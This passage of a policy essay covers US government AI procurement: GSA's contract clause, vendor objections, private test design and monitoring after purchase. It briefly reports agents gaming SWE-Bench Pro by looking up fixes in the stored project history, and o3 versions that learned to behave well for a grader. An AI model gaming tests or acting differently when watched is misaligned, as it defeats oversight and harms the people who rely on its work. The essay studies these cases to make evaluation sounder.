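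A General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause on AI took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, it covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for truthfulness, bias, safety and other factors. Vendors must give notice within seven days of a change that makes the model's performance or truthfulness materially worse, and the government can suspend use at any time.

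The clause therefore permits testing, but neither Will nor Wiley mentions any duty to test or to use the agency's own tasks. Of the two rules, only OMB's requires a test before purchase, and neither clearly requires testing on the agency's own work.

Vendors objected strongly to a June draft of GSA's clause, but mostly to parts that had little to do with testing. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw it. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) quotes the company as calling it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's AI does. Nvidia warned that the draft would exclude openly published models, whose makers may have no dealings with the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents government suppliers, argued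 that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control".

GSA narrowed the clause in response, including its demands on openly published models. Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) reports that one industry group still saw areas that could keep technology companies out of government work. The government may also assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", which worried the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Its legal director said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant.

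The objection about control has some merit. The benefits agency's vendor probably builds its assistant on another company's model, and an update to that model could suddenly raise the error rate. A test on the agency's own cases would measure the finished assistant's error rate, whichever company caused the errors. But a vendor facing a $625 deduction for errors it didn't cause would charge more, or insist on a model version that its supplier promises not to change.

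### When the test becomes the target

If agencies choose by test results, vendors will prepare for the tests, and the results may become as misleading as demonstrations. This has already happened to the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), a page by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

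A newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, had a different weakness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes how agents could exploit the project history stored alongside each task. An agent that looks up a fix can pass the test without showing that it can write one, so CAIS now hides that history and blocks network access.

Keeping the cases private prevents leaked answers but not faulty marking. Lu and colleagues say Cognition has no current plans to publish FrontierCode's tasks, in order to prevent such leaks. If a private test is drawn at random from the agency's own work, a vendor can prepare for it only by getting better at that kind of work. A vendor also gains less from doing well on one agency's test than on a public leaderboard that thousands of buyers read. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the stakes are lower, so the score should stay more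 informative.

Private tests can still leak through repeated use. Suppose a vendor's assistants fail on 5% of cases and the vendor may submit ten versions to a 300-case test. Even if the versions are equally good, the highest-scoring one will look about two percentage points better than it is. The agency should therefore allow one attempt per vendor. It should also run the test on its own network, as OMB suggests agencies consider, so that a vendor can't keep the questions or secretly have staff answer them.

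Replacing some of the cases regularly limits the damage from leaks. If a quarter of the cases leak and the vendor's assistant gets all of those right, a 10% failure rate will appear to be only 7.5%. An agency that replaces 100 of its 300 cases each year, for about $5,000, can compare results on the old and new cases. A much better score on the old ones is a warning sign of a leak, provided the new ones are about as hard. Scores fell between the two versions of FrontierCode, but the second was deliberately harder, so the fall can't show whether models had adapted to the first.

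Agencies could share the cost of writing test cases. OMB has told GSA to build an online repository where agencies can exchange tools for buying AI. But vendors would gain more from obtaining a shared test, and more people would handle it, so it would probably stop being useful sooner than a private one.

Monitoring after purchase is the hardest of these checks to game because it tests the assistant on its actual work. If officials check a random sample of finished files, the assistant cannot predict which ones they will pick. This also guards against a system that has learned to behave well for a grader, as the later versions of o3 did.

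Monitoring is slow, however. Suppose a model update raises the assistant's failure rate from 2% to 6%, and the agency checks 100 files a month and investigates whenever it finds six or more errors. This rule would cause a false alarm in only about 1.5% of normal months. The agency would have a 56% chance of noticing the change in the first month and a 91% chance within three. If it handles 100,000 cases a year, applicants would receive about 1,000 extra wrong answers in those three months, and officials would then have to find and correct them in unchecked files.
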